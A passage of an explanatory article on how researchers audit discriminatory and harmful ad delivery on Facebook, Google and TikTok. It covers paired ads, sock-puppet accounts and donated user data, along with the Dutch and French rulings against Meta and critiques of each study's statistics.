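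In all six comparisons, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger Black share. The difference was statistically significant in five of them. The exception was one of the two comparisons between American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, the pair with the most similar Black enrolment rates.

The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' real ads. The for-profit colleges' ads more often showed Black people and the public colleges' more often showed white people, so the researchers picked one typical ad from each. The gap widened and was now significant for all three pairs. For Strayer and Colorado State, it rose from 7 percentage points in one of the neutral comparisons to 11 in one with real pictures. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' results on the person pictured.

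A further test used three universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment: DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser. Keiser had since become a non-profit. The researchers paired them with the same public universities, again using real pictures. All three ads reached an audience with a larger share of Black people than the paired public university's ad did, and the difference was significant for two. DeVry's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State.

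The direction of this gap matters because students at for-profit colleges are more likely to default on their loans, and have lower earnings and employment, than comparable students elsewhere, according to research that Imana and colleagues cite. One study points to high debt and poor results for Black students in particular. Ads for these riskier colleges therefore reach relatively more Black users, while ads for public colleges reach relatively more white users. The audit did not follow anyone who saw the ads, so it couldn't measure how many people enrolled or were worse off.

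This steering can happen without any advertiser asking for it. If for-profit colleges recruited Black students heavily in the past, those students' clicks and visits can lead a model to predict that other Black users are good prospects. A college could then stop targeting by race and still get a racially skewed audience. The sums involved can be large, since the median marketing cost of recruiting one student to a for-profit college exceeds $4,000. Meta introduced VRS for housing ads in 2023 and later extended it to job and credit ads, but it did not cover education ads.

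### What the objection keeps

These audits make it hard to attribute the skew to job qualifications or to a general interest in education, but they do not rule out a preference for a particular employer or college. More men may want to work at a car dealership than at a jewellery store, even if they are qualified for both jobs. Black users may recognise Strayer's name because they know people who studied there. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with a college and ties to its alumni could affect their results. They tried to limit both by choosing non-elite colleges and an audience with no particular connection to the colleges' locations.

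Meta's forecasts could therefore be accurate, but an outside auditor can't see them to check. If groups respond at different rates, equal delivery causes the loss in performance that Baumann and colleagues identified. Suppose an advertiser buys 9,000 views of a job ad, all at the same price, and 2% of men and 1% of women click. Sending 6,000 views to men and 3,000 to women produces 150 clicks. An equal split produces 135, or 10% fewer.

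But the employer needs qualified applicants, and the share of people who click and are qualified may differ between men and women. Suppose a quarter of the men who click are qualified, compared with half of the women who click. Each group then supplies one qualified applicant for every 200 views, so both ways of dividing the 9,000 views produce 45. Equal delivery reduces clicks but not qualified applicants. If the women who click are less often qualified than the men, equal delivery loses the employer a larger share of qualified applicants than of clicks.

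One way to decide which differences in ad delivery are unfair is to apply equality of opportunity, a fairness standard that requires qualified people in each group to see the ad at equal rates. If fewer women than men are trained mechanics, the audience for a mechanic's job can contain fewer women. But a trained woman should have the same chance of seeing the ad as a trained man, even if women like her click less often. An auditor would need data on individual users to test this directly. Pairing ads for two similar jobs is a substitute, because people qualified for one job should also be qualified for the other.

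With college ads, accurate predictions can make the problem worse, because the better a system predicts who will respond to a poor-value course, the more efficiently it can find people whom the course may harm. The public colleges in these tests also offered part-time online degrees and admitted most applicants, which weakens the defence that for-profit colleges give people a chance to study when other colleges will not.

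### Global Witness takes its tests to regulators

Global Witness became interested in job ads in April 2019, when it looked up Facebook's own recruitment ads in the Ad Library. Only 3% of the people who had seen one of them were 55 or older, although nearly 20% of Facebook's British users were in that age group. Global Witness could not tell from these figures whether Facebook had chosen a young audience as an advertiser or its delivery system had skewed the audience young, so it bought ads itself. In addition to the mechanic and nursery nurse ads, it ran ads for pilots and psychologists. In Britain, 75% of the people who saw the pilot ads were men, and 77% of those who saw the psychologist ads were women.

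Later tests ran in France and the Netherlands over two-day periods between February and April 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which quotes CNN. In the Netherlands, men made up 79% of the audience for a chef job ad, and women made up 97% of the audience for a receptionist job ad, according to Ekklesia. In France, men made up 12% of the audience for a psychologist job ad, and women made up about a quarter of the audience for a pilot job ad.

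The pattern had exceptions. Women made up 45% of the audience for a pilot ad in South Africa, but only 39% of the audience for a psychologist ad in India. The Indian figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the audience could still be skewed towards women if they make up less than 39% of Facebook's users there.

These tests do less to rule out differences in qualifications than the paired ads for jobs at Domino's and Instacart. Mechanics and receptionists need different training, and fewer women than men may have trained as mechanics. Global Witness and its partners, Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French women's rights group Fondation des Femmes, still used the results in complaints to the Dutch and French equality bodies on June 12, 2023.

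### What the Dutch and French bodies accepted

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta on February 18, 2025. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, explains the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute first decided that showing job ads on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law. Meta's Irish company, which provides that service, therefore has a duty not to discriminate through it. The Global Witness tests raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute.

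Dividing the burden of proof this way let outsiders win without seeing the algorithm. They had to show a pattern that called for an explanation, but they did not have to identify its cause inside the system. Meta has the forecasts and delivery records that could show whether qualifications or something else produced the pattern. The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) takes a similar approach to employers. In a note on recruitment, it explains that a selection procedure that outsiders can't understand or check contributes to a presumption of discrimination, and other facts can then complete the case.

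The Institute also relied on Meta's admission that its system can use gender. According to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the Institute found that Meta did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* adds that feedback from clicks could reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. The Institute found that Meta had not shown that it monitored this feedback.

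The ruling establishes that Meta had to answer the test results and that its answer was inadequate. It does not establish how much of the skew came from gender data, or whether Meta's predictions were accurate. Imana and colleagues describe a similar approach in American law, the doctrine of disparate impact. Under it, if outcomes differ significantly by a protected trait such as race, a claim can proceed without identifying the cause, and the platform then has to justify the difference. No court has applied that reasoning to their education results.

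The French Defender of Rights (Défenseur des droits) also received a complaint based on outside tests of who saw the ads. Its October 2025 decision, quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, concluded that Facebook's system for distributing job offers "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender".

### The force of the rulings

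Neither ruling forced Meta to change its system. The Dutch decision is not legally binding, though Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, told CNN the decision could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change the algorithm. The French body recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to make job ads non-discriminatory, according to Reuters. The body gave Meta three months to fix the problem, Anadolu Agency reports.

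Meta declined to comment to CNN on the Dutch ruling. During the case, it had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In 2023, it replied to the Global Witness findings that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender, but the complaint was about delivery. Meta publicly rejected the French decision on November 4, 2025.

The French deadline fell in early 2026. In an interview that Anadolu Agency published on October 16, 2026, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann called the Dutch decision a precedent, saying it was the first time an equality body had confirmed that a large technology company has a duty of care. The interview mentions no fine, court judgment or change to Facebook's delivery system resulting from either ruling. The complainants had also gone to the data protection authorities in both countries.

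Bannor suspects that ethnic origin and religion also affect delivery, but the tests could show only differences by sex and age. People from the same social background often live in the same neighbourhoods, so a system that uses location could show residents of some areas more ads for manual jobs without having any data on their origin or income.

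## Simulated users and what they are shown

An auditor who buys ads learns only about those ads, and only about the traits that the platform reports to advertisers. Posing as a viewer avoids both limits, because a sock-puppet account receives ads from whichever companies are buying and can have almost any declared age, habit or interest.

Such an audit usually goes like this:

1. The auditor creates accounts that differ in one trait, such as the age entered at registration.
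2. A program gives the accounts matching histories by searching for the same topics, watching the same kinds of video or visiting the same websites.
3. The accounts run at the same time and from the same place, and the program records everything that appears.
4. People or software classify the results, for instance by whether an item is an ad and what it promotes.
5. The auditor compares the accounts and works out whether chance could explain the difference.

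The history can itself be the trait under test. Two accounts might be identical until one of them starts visiting gambling sites.

Sock-puppet audits compare the ads shown to different simulated users. They give a better picture of what a certain kind of user encounters than paired-ad audits, which run different ads to the same audience, but the auditor can't see how other people's ads were targeted. If a male account receives more ads for executive jobs than a female one, the advertiser may have targeted men.

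### Ads that mentioned arrests

An early test varied the search term instead of the account. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) started with first names given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Darnell, or mostly to white babies, such as Geoffrey and Jill. She found 2,184 full names of real people online. In the autumn of 2012, she searched for each one on Google.com and on Reuters.com, where Google also supplied ads. She cleared the browser's cookies before every search so that earlier searches would not affect the result.

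Many of the ads came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some included a question about whether the person had been arrested, while others only offered information about them. On Reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 291 of the company's 488 ads for Black-identifying names (60%) and 308 of its 638 ads for white-identifying names (48%). A two-proportion test gives a Z of about 3.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On Google.com, 335 of 366 ads for Black-identifying names (92%) suggested an arrest, compared with 53 of 66 for white-identifying names (80%).

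The ads' wording did not depend on whether the person had an arrest record. One woman's name brought up an arrest ad although the company had no arrest record for her. Three women called Jill had arrest records in its database, but their ads didn't mention arrest. The person at risk is the one being searched for, perhaps by an employer checking a job applicant.

Sweeney could not tell what caused the difference. Google let an advertiser supply several versions of an ad, showed them equally often at first, and then favored whichever drew the most clicks. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest ads for Black-identifying names. Or it might have supplied the same ads for all names, and people searching for Black-identifying names might have clicked on the arrest version more often. The company's founders told Sweeney that they gave Google the same text for groups of last names, without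 regard to first names.

In their lecture slides, *Responsible Data Science*, Stoyanovich and Wood quote denials from both companies. Google said its ad service did no racial profiling, and Instant Checkmate said it had no technology to connect a name with a race. Both statements could be true if the clicks caused the difference.

### AdFisher and the job-coaching ads

For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta built AdFisher, a program that runs this kind of experiment with many simulated users. In one experiment, they tested whether the gender listed on Google's Ad Settings page affected the ads that job seekers saw. Each simulated user was a browser with no history. AdFisher ran the browsers in blocks of ten, randomly setting half of each block to male and half to female. All the browsers visited 100 popular employment websites, then collected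 the text ads that Google supplied to the *Times of India* site. In total, 1,000 browsers collected 43,393 ads.

A researcher who picks the most unevenly shown of several hundred ads and then tests it on the same data will often get a false positive. AdFisher avoids this by using separate data for training and testing. It trained a classifier on 900 browsers to predict each browser's gender setting from the ads it received, then tested the classifier on the other 100. The classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

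AdFisher used a permutation test to check whether the classifier's 93% score could be luck. If the gender setting has no effect on ads, the labels "male" and "female" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should make little difference to the score. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels. AdFisher shuffled labels only within blocks of ten browsers, because browsers that run on different days see different ads. There are 252 ways to label five browsers in a block as male, so if only the real labelling gave the top score, the p-value for one block would be 1/252, or 0.4%. After a million shuffles and a correction for running several gender experiments, the p-value was below 0.00005.

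The test moves each browser between groups together with all its ads, so it doesn't assume that the ads are independent. That assumption would be wrong because ads shown to different browsers draw on the same advertisers' budgets, and one browser can receive the same ad many times.

The ads that best distinguished the male browsers from the female ones came from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000. They appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group. The main version of the ad reached 402 male browsers and 60 female ones.

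In the other four gender experiments, the classifier did little or no better than guessing, with scores between 48% and 57%. One of them repeated the original set-up two months later, when the coaching ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male browsers, but they were too few to produce a significant result. The first experiment is strong evidence that the gender setting affected ads in May 2014, but the effect came mostly from one advertiser.

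Datta and colleagues could not say whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its ads to men, or Google's models might have predicted that men were more likely to click. Other advertisers might also have outbid the service for ad space shown to women. According to Stoyanovich and Wood, follow-up work in 2018 found that advertisers could use Google's system to target job ads by gender, so targeting remains a possible cause. The coaching service and Google had the records needed to identify the cause.

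AdFisher could also test sensitive interests. After one group of browsers visited 100 websites about substance abuse, 16% of the ads they received were for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed. A comparison group received none. Google's Ad Settings page, which is supposed to show users what Google has inferred about them, listed no interests for either group. The Watershed ads appeared again in three variations of the experiment.

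Watershed's own site was among the 100, so the centre may have been paying to reach people who had already visited it, a practice called remarketing. The ads therefore don't show that Google had inferred an addiction. Still, visiting pages about a sensitive problem was enough to change which ads a browser received, and the user couldn't see this on the settings page.

### The EU ban and what it counts as an ad

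Article 28(2) of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans platforms from showing a user ads based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

The DSA counts something as an advertisement only if the platform receives payment for promoting it. The ban applies when a sports brand buys ad space from TikTok, but not when it pays an influencer to praise its shoes in a video, because TikTok receives none of that money. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used sock puppets to test how TikTok treats minors in both cases.

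### Three pairs of accounts on TikTok

The researchers created pairs of accounts. Each pair had one user aged 16 or 17 and another aged 20 or 21, with the same gender, location in Germany and interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. The researchers kept the ages close so that any difference in what the two were shown was more likely to reflect their legal status than the tastes of different generations. They dropped a fourth pair, which followed politics, because neither software nor people could reliably label many of its videos.

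Each account first spent a day establishing its interest. It searched for relevant terms, such as "skincare" for beauty, and a language model checked whether each video matched the interest. When one did, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Then, for ten days in December 2025, the account spent an hour a day on TikTok's For You feed of recommended videos. It engaged with matching videos in the same way and skipped the rest.

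The six accounts received 7,095 videos. A second model used three frames from each to identify 1,346 that contained advertising. It recorded the topic of each of these and sorted them into formal ads, which TikTok sells, and influencer or brand content, with or without a label disclosing its commercial purpose.

An account interested in fitness might see many fitness ads simply because TikTok is full of them. The researchers therefore subtracted a baseline:

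**profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic at same-age accounts with other interests**

The account of the 17-year-old interested in fitness received 45 influencer and brand ads, of which 40 (88.9%) were about fitness. The other two minors' accounts received 192 influencer and brand ads, of which 10 (5.2%) were about fitness. The profiling effect is the difference, 83.7 percentage points. The last three columns below give the same calculation for all six accounts' influencer and brand ads.

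| Interest and age | Videos | Formal ads | Influencer and brand ads | Matching the interest | Baseline | Profiling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 651 | 21 | 148 | 92% | 6% | 86 points |
| Beauty, 21 | 1,088 | 6 | 240 | 64% | 4% | 60 points |
| Fitness, 17 | 876 | 0 | 45 | 89% | 5% | 84 points |
| Fitness, 20 | 2,341 | 301 | 233 | 92% | 25% | 67 points |
| Gaming, 16 | 868 | 7 | 44 | 93% | 0% | 93 points |
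| Gaming, 21 | 1,271 | 208 | 93 | 88% | 1% | 87 points |

Two of the three minors received almost no formal ads. Among the accounts interested in fitness, the adult received 301 and the minor none. Among the gaming accounts, the adult received 208 and the minor 7. The minor interested in beauty received more than the adult, 21 compared with 6.

Solarova and colleagues found no consistent profiling in the minors' formal ads and concluded that TikTok was complying with the ban. The evidence is thin because the three minors received only 28 formal ads between them. Three of the seven shown to the gaming minor were about gaming, compared with 2 of the 21 shown to the other minors. This profiling effect of 33 points is just significant by the researchers' test, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The gaming adult's formal ads had a profiling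 effect of 14 points. An effect of that size for the gaming minor would have meant about one extra gaming ad among the seven, which is too small a difference to detect.

### Personalisation outside the ban

The results are much clearer for influencer and brand content, where the profiling effect for minors was 84 to 93 points, compared with 10 to 16 points for formal ads shown to adults. Solarova and colleagues describe this as profiling 5 to 8 times stronger than the law allows for adults in formal advertising.

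That ratio compares two ways of delivering ads as well as two age groups. Adults' influencer and brand ads were also heavily profiled, at 60 to 87 points, so the larger difference is between the For You feed and the ads TikTok sells. The feed recommends videos that match a user's apparent interests, so an account that watches and likes fitness videos will get more of them, including some that advertise protein powder. This can happen without the recommender detecting that a video is commercial, and without anyone at TikTok deciding to profile ads to teenagers.

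TikTok could therefore comply with the ban in the ads it sold while its feed kept matching other advertising to minors' interests. Meta's 2019 settlement in the United States left a similar gap because it did not cover ad delivery. The TikTok audit does not show that the ban pushed advertisers towards influencers, since there was no comparable audit from before the ban.

Most of this advertising is also hard for outsiders to find. TikTok requires creators to label commercial videos, but only 14 of the 237 influencer and brand ads that reached the minors carried a label. TikTok's public library of commercial content includes such videos only if the creator has labelled them. Auditors can find the unlabelled ones with sock puppets, which record the whole feed.

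Solarova and colleagues want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose instead of by who receives payment. They would extend the ban on profiling minors to everything that definition covers, and make platforms responsible for finding and correcting missing labels.

### How much six accounts can show

The researchers' significance tests treat every ad as a separate observation. But an account's early videos affect what it watches, which affects what TikTok recommends next, so hundreds of ads can reflect a few early events. The tests should instead treat each account as one observation, which would give this audit six observations.

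Applying AdFisher's permutation test to age would mean swapping the labels "minor" and "adult" within each pair. Three pairs allow only eight arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/8, or 12.5%, even if every pair differs in the same direction. The evidence on interests is stronger. There are six ways to assign three interests to the three minors and six for the adults, making 36 combinations. Only the real combination matches every account's interest to the most common topic in its influencer and brand ads, so the p-value is 1/36, or about 3%. This is reasonable evidence that the feed matched ads to interests, but it is far weaker than the researchers' p-value of less than 0.1% suggests.

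One unusual account can also distort the comparison between ages. The adult interested in beauty received 81 fitness ads from influencers and brands, which lowered that account's profiling effect and raised the baseline for the adult interested in fitness. Without those ads, the two adults' effects would have been about 93 and 91 points, higher than those of their paired minors. The table is therefore weak evidence that TikTok's feed profiles minors more strongly than adults.

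Even accounts that behave identically can receive quite different videos. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), a study by an overlapping team, compared the hashtags on videos that matching accounts received. Similarity averaged about 10%, but ranged from 2% to 28% across pairs of accounts. These scores are less alarming than they look, because videos within a single account's feed were only about 20% similar. Still, the wide range makes it risky to rely on one account of each type.

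*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a larger audit, in which Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 sock puppets on X during the 2024 American presidential election. On TikTok, Solarova and colleagues needed powerful computers to analyse videos as they arrived and people to supervise the accounts, which limited how many accounts they could run.

### Differences from real teenagers

TikTok could tell the accounts' ages only from the dates of birth entered at registration. The audit therefore tested how TikTok treats people who say they are minors. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 may receive the same formal ads as an adult, and the audit did not test whether TikTok would detect the false age.

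Each account also had only one interest, acquired in a day, and engaged with nothing else. Real teenagers usually have several interests and may have used the platform for years. A teenager who skips some fitness videos and lingers on cooking videos would give TikTok a less uniform signal, so the profiling effect could well be smaller for ordinary teenagers.

TikTok may not have recorded some of the simulated behaviour. Mosnar and colleagues used data-access requests to check what TikTok had recorded about their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. The accounts in the later advertising audit also used the website, so the videos they watched may have shaped their feeds more than their likes did.

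Errors in machine labelling are a smaller worry. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the software about the type of ad in roughly 90% of cases. Mistakes could still inflate the profiling effect, because an ordinary video wrongly labelled as an ad in a fitness account's feed will probably be about fitness. But even if 5 of the 45 influencer and brand ads in the fitness minor's feed were really ordinary fitness videos, removing them would lower the share of matching ads only from 89% (40 of 45) to 88% (35 of 40).

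### When the platform notices

A platform that detects an automated account can block it or send it different material. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers often hide the fact that their accounts are fake to keep the results realistic. This can break a platform's terms of service, but Solarova and colleagues argue that the DSA permits it for research into systemic risks.

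TikTok banned five of the accounts run by Mosnar and colleagues towards the end of their audit and another 15 afterwards. Bans were so frequent in Italy that the researchers could not run the audit there. They suspect that some of their proxy servers, which make an account appear to be in a chosen country, were actually elsewhere. Auditors can see a ban, but if a platform quietly changed what it showed a suspected bot, they might mistake the result for an ordinary user's feed.

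Findings can also go out of date quickly. An earlier audit had found that following a creator affected TikTok's recommendations most. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the audit more than three years later, they found watching a video had the strongest effect, though the missing records of follows may explain part of the change. The repeat took about nine person-months, partly because TikTok had changed its web pages and some of the original code was incomplete or unavailable.

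## Donated data and what real people are shown

To learn what ads people see when they have lost money to a scam or are trying to give up gambling, auditors ask volunteers for a record of the ads on their screens, since a simulated user can't be in either position. Auditors collect these records through a browser extension, a phone app that records the screen, or the copy of personal data that people have a right to request under European law.

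A browser extension reads each Facebook page as the volunteer scrolls. It can save every ad along with its "Why am I seeing this?" explanation, so it's the most useful of these tools for working out who chose the audience. But it misses everything the volunteer sees in the phone app.

Phone capture fills that gap. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, has built MOAT, an app that records the screen and uses image analysis to find ads on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It ignores all other posts, which improves volunteers' privacy, according to the research blog snurb.info. It may therefore miss unlabelled influencer ads like those in the TikTok audit. The app relies on an Android feature, and a picture of an ad doesn't include the explanation of its targeting.

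Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection* that data exports cover all of a person's devices, as well as information that other companies passed to the platform. The exports record ads much less completely. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) found in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* that Instagram's export gives only the advertiser's name and the time of each ad, and goes back two weeks at most. TikTok's covers six months or more but doesn't mark which videos were ads. YouTube's does mark them, but when the researchers requested one account's history again, 12% of the earlier entries were missing, and nearly 62% of the missing entries were ads.

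None of these exports shows why the person saw a particular ad, but Instagram's lists advertisers that reached the person through a customer list, a website visit or a shop visit. An auditor could use that list to help check what an extension recorded.

### A panel of 132 Facebook users

For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues used a browser extension to study who sees bad ads. They recruited 184 people in the United States through Facebook ads and Prolific, a paid survey site. All used Facebook on a computer for at least ten minutes a day, without an ad blocker. Each took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022, and 132 supplied the 30 or more ads needed to count as active.

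The 184 recruits sent in 165,556 impressions of 88,509 different ads. The researchers randomly sampled up to 200 ads per person per month, and people labelled 32,587 of them by hand. To check a suspected scam, labellers visited the advertiser's website and Facebook page and looked for customer reviews. The researchers avoided machine labelling because they thought software could not do such checks.

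They grouped four categories as problematic:

- **Deceptive** ads make fraudulent or misleading offers, such as a guaranteed monthly income.
- **Potentially prohibited** ads appear to break Facebook's own rules, for instance by selling tobacco, unsafe supplements or places in a multilevel marketing scheme.
- **Clickbait** ads hold back information or use sensational wording to get a click.
- **Sensitive** ads sell things that Facebook allows under extra conditions, including loans, weight-loss programmes, gambling and alcohol.

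The grouping is based on participants' opinions. In a monthly survey, they said what they liked and disliked about each of up to 35 ads they had received. They disliked about half of the deceptive, prohibited and clickbait ads and 44% of the sensitive ones, compared with 29% of neutral ads, which were mostly for everyday products.

An ad that people dislike is not necessarily harmful, and the survey had no question about whether anyone had lost money. The largest group of problematic ads advertised financial products, ranging from high-interest loans to savings accounts. The figures for deceptive ads and clickbait are therefore better evidence of harmful targeting than the total.

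### Who received the problematic ads

For the median participant, 10% of ads were problematic, but for some the share was more than three times as high. Deceptive ads were the most concentrated category, with 36 people receiving 80% of the impressions, compared with 60 people for neutral ads. Some of this difference is probably due to chance. The labellers found 542 deceptive ads, or about four per person, so even if the ads were distributed at random, some people would see none and others would see eight or more.

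To compare groups, the researchers fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much each trait adds to a person's share of problematic ads when the other traits stay the same:

**share = 12% + 5.1 points if born before 1980 − 6.4 points if a woman + smaller terms for race, ethnicity and education**

The 12% is the estimate for a white, non-Hispanic man born in 1980 or later who has no degree. For otherwise similar people born before 1980, the expected share is 17.1% for men and 10.7% for women. Most of the difference between men and women came from financial ads.

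Separate regressions for each category showed that the share of clickbait was 1.7 percentage points higher in older participants' ads, and the share of deceptive ads was 1.1 points higher. Both shares more than double from their baselines, clickbait from 1.2% of ads to 2.9% and deceptive ads from 0.8% to 1.9%. The share of clickbait was 1.3 points higher in Black participants' ads.

The age difference in total problematic ads is the best supported of these results, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 8 points. The result for Black participants is much less certain. It comes from 32 people, and its interval runs from about 0 to 2 points. The researchers estimated 36 differences (six traits in six regressions), so about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no group differed.

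### Separating the advertiser from the platform

These figures combine targeting and delivery. Older people may see more clickbait because advertisers select them or because Facebook does. Ali and colleagues separated the two in steps:

1. They read the targeting that Facebook disclosed for each ad. About half of all ads specified an age range, and deceptive and clickbait ads included older people more often than neutral ads did.
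2. They asked Facebook's advertising system how many people fitted each ad's targeting. The median was 168 million for clickbait and 118 million for neutral ads. A larger eligible audience leaves more of the choice to Facebook.
3. They kept only the ads whose advertisers had left the default setting in place, which made all 267 million adult users in the United States eligible. This was true of 22% of problematic ads.
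4. They ran the regressions again on those ads alone. If advertisers' selections had caused a skew, it should now disappear.

| Difference in share of ads | All ads | Ads open to all US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Older people, all problematic ads | +5.1 points | +7.7 points |
| Older people, clickbait | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Older people, deceptive | +1.1 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Black people, clickbait | +1.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
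| Hispanic people, deceptive | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.8 |
| Women, all problematic ads | −6.4 | −5.9 |

The estimated skew in clickbait towards older people more than doubled, which is good evidence that ad delivery contributed to it. Advertisers also contributed by choosing older audiences for other clickbait ads.

The figures in the second column don't support Ali and colleagues' inference that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them. The estimate hardly changed. It lost statistical significance because the smaller set of ads made it less precise, with an interval from −2 to 4 points. Delivery may have contributed as much to this skew as targeting did. The same goes for deceptive ads and older people. The result for Hispanic participants is significant but comes from only 16 people.

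### Where the inference could fail

The method depends on Facebook having disclosed all of the targeting. About a quarter of the ads used a custom audience, which is either the advertiser's own list of people or a "lookalike" group that Facebook builds from users similar to those on a list. If Facebook's explanation left out the custom audience, the ad would look open to everyone. Older research found that explanations named only one targeting criterion per ad. Ali and colleagues often saw several, so disclosure had improved, but they had no way to confirm that it was complete.

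*Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) gives more reason for doubt. It looked at ads for services that people could use only in one area, such as local events and health clinics. For 67% of these ads, Facebook's explanation gave only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States. Either the explanations omitted an area that the advertiser had chosen, or Meta's software had worked out the area itself. Castleman and Korolova suspect the software, because Meta now encourages advertisers to let its Advantage+ tools find their audience. An auditor who repeated the 2023 method today could easily mistake a targeted ad for an untargeted one.

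Competition is a bigger problem. Suppose an untargeted shop ad is worth 2 cents per view and an untargeted clickbait ad 1 cent, whoever the viewer is. The shop ad enters half of all auctions, and a phone company bids 1.5 cents, but only for people under 40. The shop ad then wins half of the auctions in each age group. The phone company wins the rest for younger people, and the clickbait ad wins the rest for older people. Clickbait makes up half of the untargeted ads older people see and none of those younger people see, although the platform's predictions are the same for both groups.

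The skew in this example arises in delivery, as Ali and colleagues say, but its cause is another advertiser's targeting. They could not see budgets or rival bids, so they can't tell this kind of skew from one caused by a model that predicts more clicks from older people. In their 2019 experiments, they held competition equal and found that Facebook's software still sorted viewers by an ad's content. This makes it more plausible that the predictions also affected who saw clickbait, but the 2019 ads were for different things.

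The time of day when people use Facebook could also matter. Comparing shares of ads accounts for some people using Facebook more than others, but not for people using it at different times. If clickbait is more common in the early morning and older people log on earlier, the result will look like a skew by age. Participants also joined over several months, so the data for different age groups may come from different seasons.

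These findings apply only to the Facebook website on computers. Ali and colleagues expect that the phone app shows similar ads, but they couldn't check this with their extension.

### Asking Facebook for fewer ads

Facebook tells users that they will get fewer ads about a topic if they mark it "See less". This setting matters most to people who can be hurt by a topic, such as those with a history of disordered eating.

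Castleman and Korolova tested the setting in early 2024 with 201 Facebook users. They assigned the topic of parenting to 110 parents of young children, and body weight control to 91 people who had dieted. Participants shared 8 ads from their feeds in the first round, then 7 in each of two more rounds about a week apart. At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half to mark their topic "See less". The table gives the average share of ads on the topic, counting partly related ads as half.

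| Topic and group | First round | A week after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, setting unchanged | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, setting unchanged | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The researchers partly caused the rises. Many participants had seen no ads on their topic, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which track visitors for Facebook.

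Castleman and Korolova found no significant difference between the groups and concluded that the control is ineffective. But compared with the group that changed nothing, the share of ads on the topic fell on average by 8.5 percentage points for parenting and 5.6 for body weight. With at most 22 ads per person, the study could easily have missed a real but moderate effect. Still, the setting did not let people avoid the ads entirely, since those who had asked for fewer ads about body weight still saw them in about one in nine ad slots.

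The setting may also work least well for the people Facebook considers most interested. A week after marking parenting "See less", women aged 25 to 45 still got 18.3% of their ads on the topic, compared with 4.1% for the other participants who did so. The difference in how far the two groups' shares fell has a p-value of 0.02, or 0.09 after correcting for the number of tests.

### Gambling, alcohol and fast food in Australia

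The Australian Ad Observatory, a joint project of several universities, has used donated data on a larger scale. In its first phase, 1,909 people contributed 328,107 different Facebook ads, according to the ADM+S Centre's *The Australian Ad Observatory* (2024). The Centre's *Findings from the largest collection of online targeted advertisements revealed* (2024) reports that the collection included unlawful scams and possibly unlawful gambling ads.

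*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) analysed 435,314 ad impressions from 891 of the project's users. The researchers used a language model to sort the ads by subject, counted how many of each user's ads each week were for gambling, and compared users by age, gender, income, education, employment and political party. They found that gambling ads went disproportionately to socioeconomically vulnerable people. They describe this as algorithmic bias, but their regression doesn't account for advertisers' targeting, so gambling companies, rather than the algorithm, may have selected these people.

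Northcott, Sievert and colleagues (2025) examined 1,703 ads for top-selling unhealthy food brands that had reached 367 people. Melbourne Law School's *Protecting our health online* says that fast-food ads targeted young men in the study and other ads appealed to children and their parents.

The project's phone app made it possible to study people at known risk. In a 2024 pilot, ten people who had experienced harm from alcohol or gambling, or were at risk of it, recorded their Facebook ads. They also shared Facebook's lists of the interests it had assigned to them and the advertisers that had targeted them (ADM+S Centre, *Research reveals Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians*, 2024).

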